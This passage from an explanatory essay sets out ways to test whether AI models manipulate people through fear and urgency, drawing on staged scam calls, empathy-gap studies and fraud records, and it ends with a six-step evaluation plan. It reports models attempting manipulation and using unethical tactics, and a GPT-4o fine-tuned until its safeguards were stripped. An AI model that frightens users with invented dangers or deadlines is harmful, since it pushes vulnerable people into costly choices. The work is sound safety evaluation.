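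This method can show which parts of a script people find suspicious. In the group without warnings, average suspicion fell from 5.07 at the start to 4.13 when the caller announced the recorded interview, then rose to 5.23 when he asked for bank details. The method can also compare protections. The group that saw repeated predictions was more suspicious than the group without warnings during the last two stages.

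The study revealed much less about fear. Participants' anxiety stayed about the same throughout the call, even though the caller accused them of involvement in a crime. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the initial warning made participants suspicious and limited what the study could show about anxiety. People who know a call may be staged, and whose own money is safe, have little reason to panic.

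#### What calm people get wrong

People in a calm, or "cold", state also underestimate how much a "hot" state such as fear would change their behaviour. George Loewenstein, the economist whose theory of strong feelings came up earlier, calls this the hot–cold empathy gap.

In a 2001 study, the psychologists Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked sexually harassing questions. About 62 per cent said they would confront him, and 68 per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one question. The researchers then put a small group of other women through such an interview, and all answered every question. More of these women reported fear than anger, although few of those who had only imagined the interview expected to be afraid.

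In 2012, Leaf Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues published experiments that tested the explanation more directly. People overestimated how willing they would be to do an embarrassing performance in public for money when it was hypothetical or some time away. Making them afraid beforehand reduced this willingness, which suggests their confidence had come partly from being calm.

Neither study involved a scam, so we can't use them to estimate how large the gap would be in one. But hanging up on a supposed prosecutor also takes some courage, and people watching from a quiet room probably overestimate how readily they would do it.

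In a study that asks people what they would do, this error would make fear look weaker than it is. Suppose calm advice would lead 10 people in 100 to move their savings, and a frightening message would lead 25 to do so. Asked while they feel calm, only 5 in 100 say they would move their savings after the calm advice, and 8 after the frightening message. The study would find that fear adds 3 people in 100, when it adds 15. The comparison would still be accurate if readers underestimated the effect of both messages by the same amount, but the empathy gap should be larger for the frightening one.

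A null result from this method is therefore weak evidence that fear doesn't work. To measure the method's error, an evaluator could show the messages from the proposed £2 trial to a separate group, ask them which protection plan they would choose, and compare their answers with the choices of people who had real money at stake.

### Using records of real events

Records of fraud describe people who were really frightened, and researchers can use them without frightening anyone else. Kim and colleagues based their staged call on 571 cases from the Korean National Police Agency in which scammers posed as prosecutors. Two crime profilers labelled what the scammers were trying to do at each point, and their labels agreed closely. The same steps followed one another far more often than expected by chance, so the callers were probably using a common script.

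Such transcripts can help an evaluator write realistic messages and put them in a realistic order. In these calls, the scammer established his authority and made an accusation before asking for bank details.

We can't tell from the records which tactic caused a loss, because reported cases are not a random sample of scams. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 calls and use a deadline in half of them, and 2 per cent of people lose money either way. That gives 100 victims in each half. But victims who faced a deadline realise sooner that they were tricked, and 40 per cent of them report it, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The police then receive 40 reports that mention a deadline and 20 that don't, so two-thirds of the reports involve a deadline even though it didn't make people more likely to lose money. Shame could distort the figures in the other direction if people who panicked were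 less willing to report the scam.

An AI company's chat logs do include conversations with people who ignored the advice, but they rarely show what anyone did afterwards. If the woman with £40,000 closed the chat, the log would look much the same whether she then moved her money or left it where it was.

Researchers can get stronger evidence by randomising a protection instead of a threat. A bank that planned to introduce a 24-hour delay on large transfers to new recipients could choose at random which customers got it first. If those customers lost less money to fraud, the delay would have helped some people who were already under real pressure. The result wouldn't show how much of the benefit came from customers calming down, because the delay would also give relatives time to step in. It would also mostly concern human fraudsters. But researchers would be measuring real losses without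 frightening anyone.

### Deciding whether to run a human trial

A model that rarely uses fear tactics may still be good at frightening people. A user can get it to use them more often by giving it explicit instructions, as Google DeepMind's researchers did, or by removing its safeguards. Kowal and colleagues removed GPT-4o's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Its refusal rates across five groups of harmful topics fell from 9–39 per cent to 0–2 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks set by Liu and colleagues, but it used unethical tactics heavily in the ones it accepted.

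A rare tactic can do more damage than a common one. If one model frightens 30 users in 100 and makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to choose badly, it causes an average of 0.3 extra bad choices per 100 users. Another model that frightens only 1 user in 100 but makes that person 40 points more likely to choose badly causes 0.4.

The cheap tests should therefore examine what a model can do as well as what it usually does. A sensible order would be:

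1. Use fraud records to list the tactics to look for, including false deadlines, and the order in which fraudsters use them.
2. Give the model an ordinary persuasive goal and count each tactic under several prompts and settings. Experts should check a sample of the AI judge's labels. If the model often invents dangers or deadlines, the developer has enough reason to fix it without a human trial.
3. Tell the model to use fear and urgency, and repeat this with its safeguards removed. This shows what someone misusing the model could get from it.
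4. Run the model against simulated people who vary in how much they resist. Use the results to see when it turns to fear and to find messages too severe to show anyone, but not to estimate how many people would give in.
5. Ask a small group of informed volunteers to read the milder messages and rate how frightening and believable they are. If the messages are no more alarming than those of a model that has already been through a human trial, a new trial may add little. But an evaluator shouldn't conclude that they are harmless because calm readers say they would ignore them.
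6. Run a human trial if the messages are credible, earlier trials don't answer the question, and the result could change a decision about the model.

The trial must also have enough participants to answer the question. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more likely to attempt manipulation than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective at it. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell whether the increase was real. If an evaluator can't afford enough participants, it is better to stop at the fifth step, because the trial would frighten a few hundred people and reveal almost nothing.
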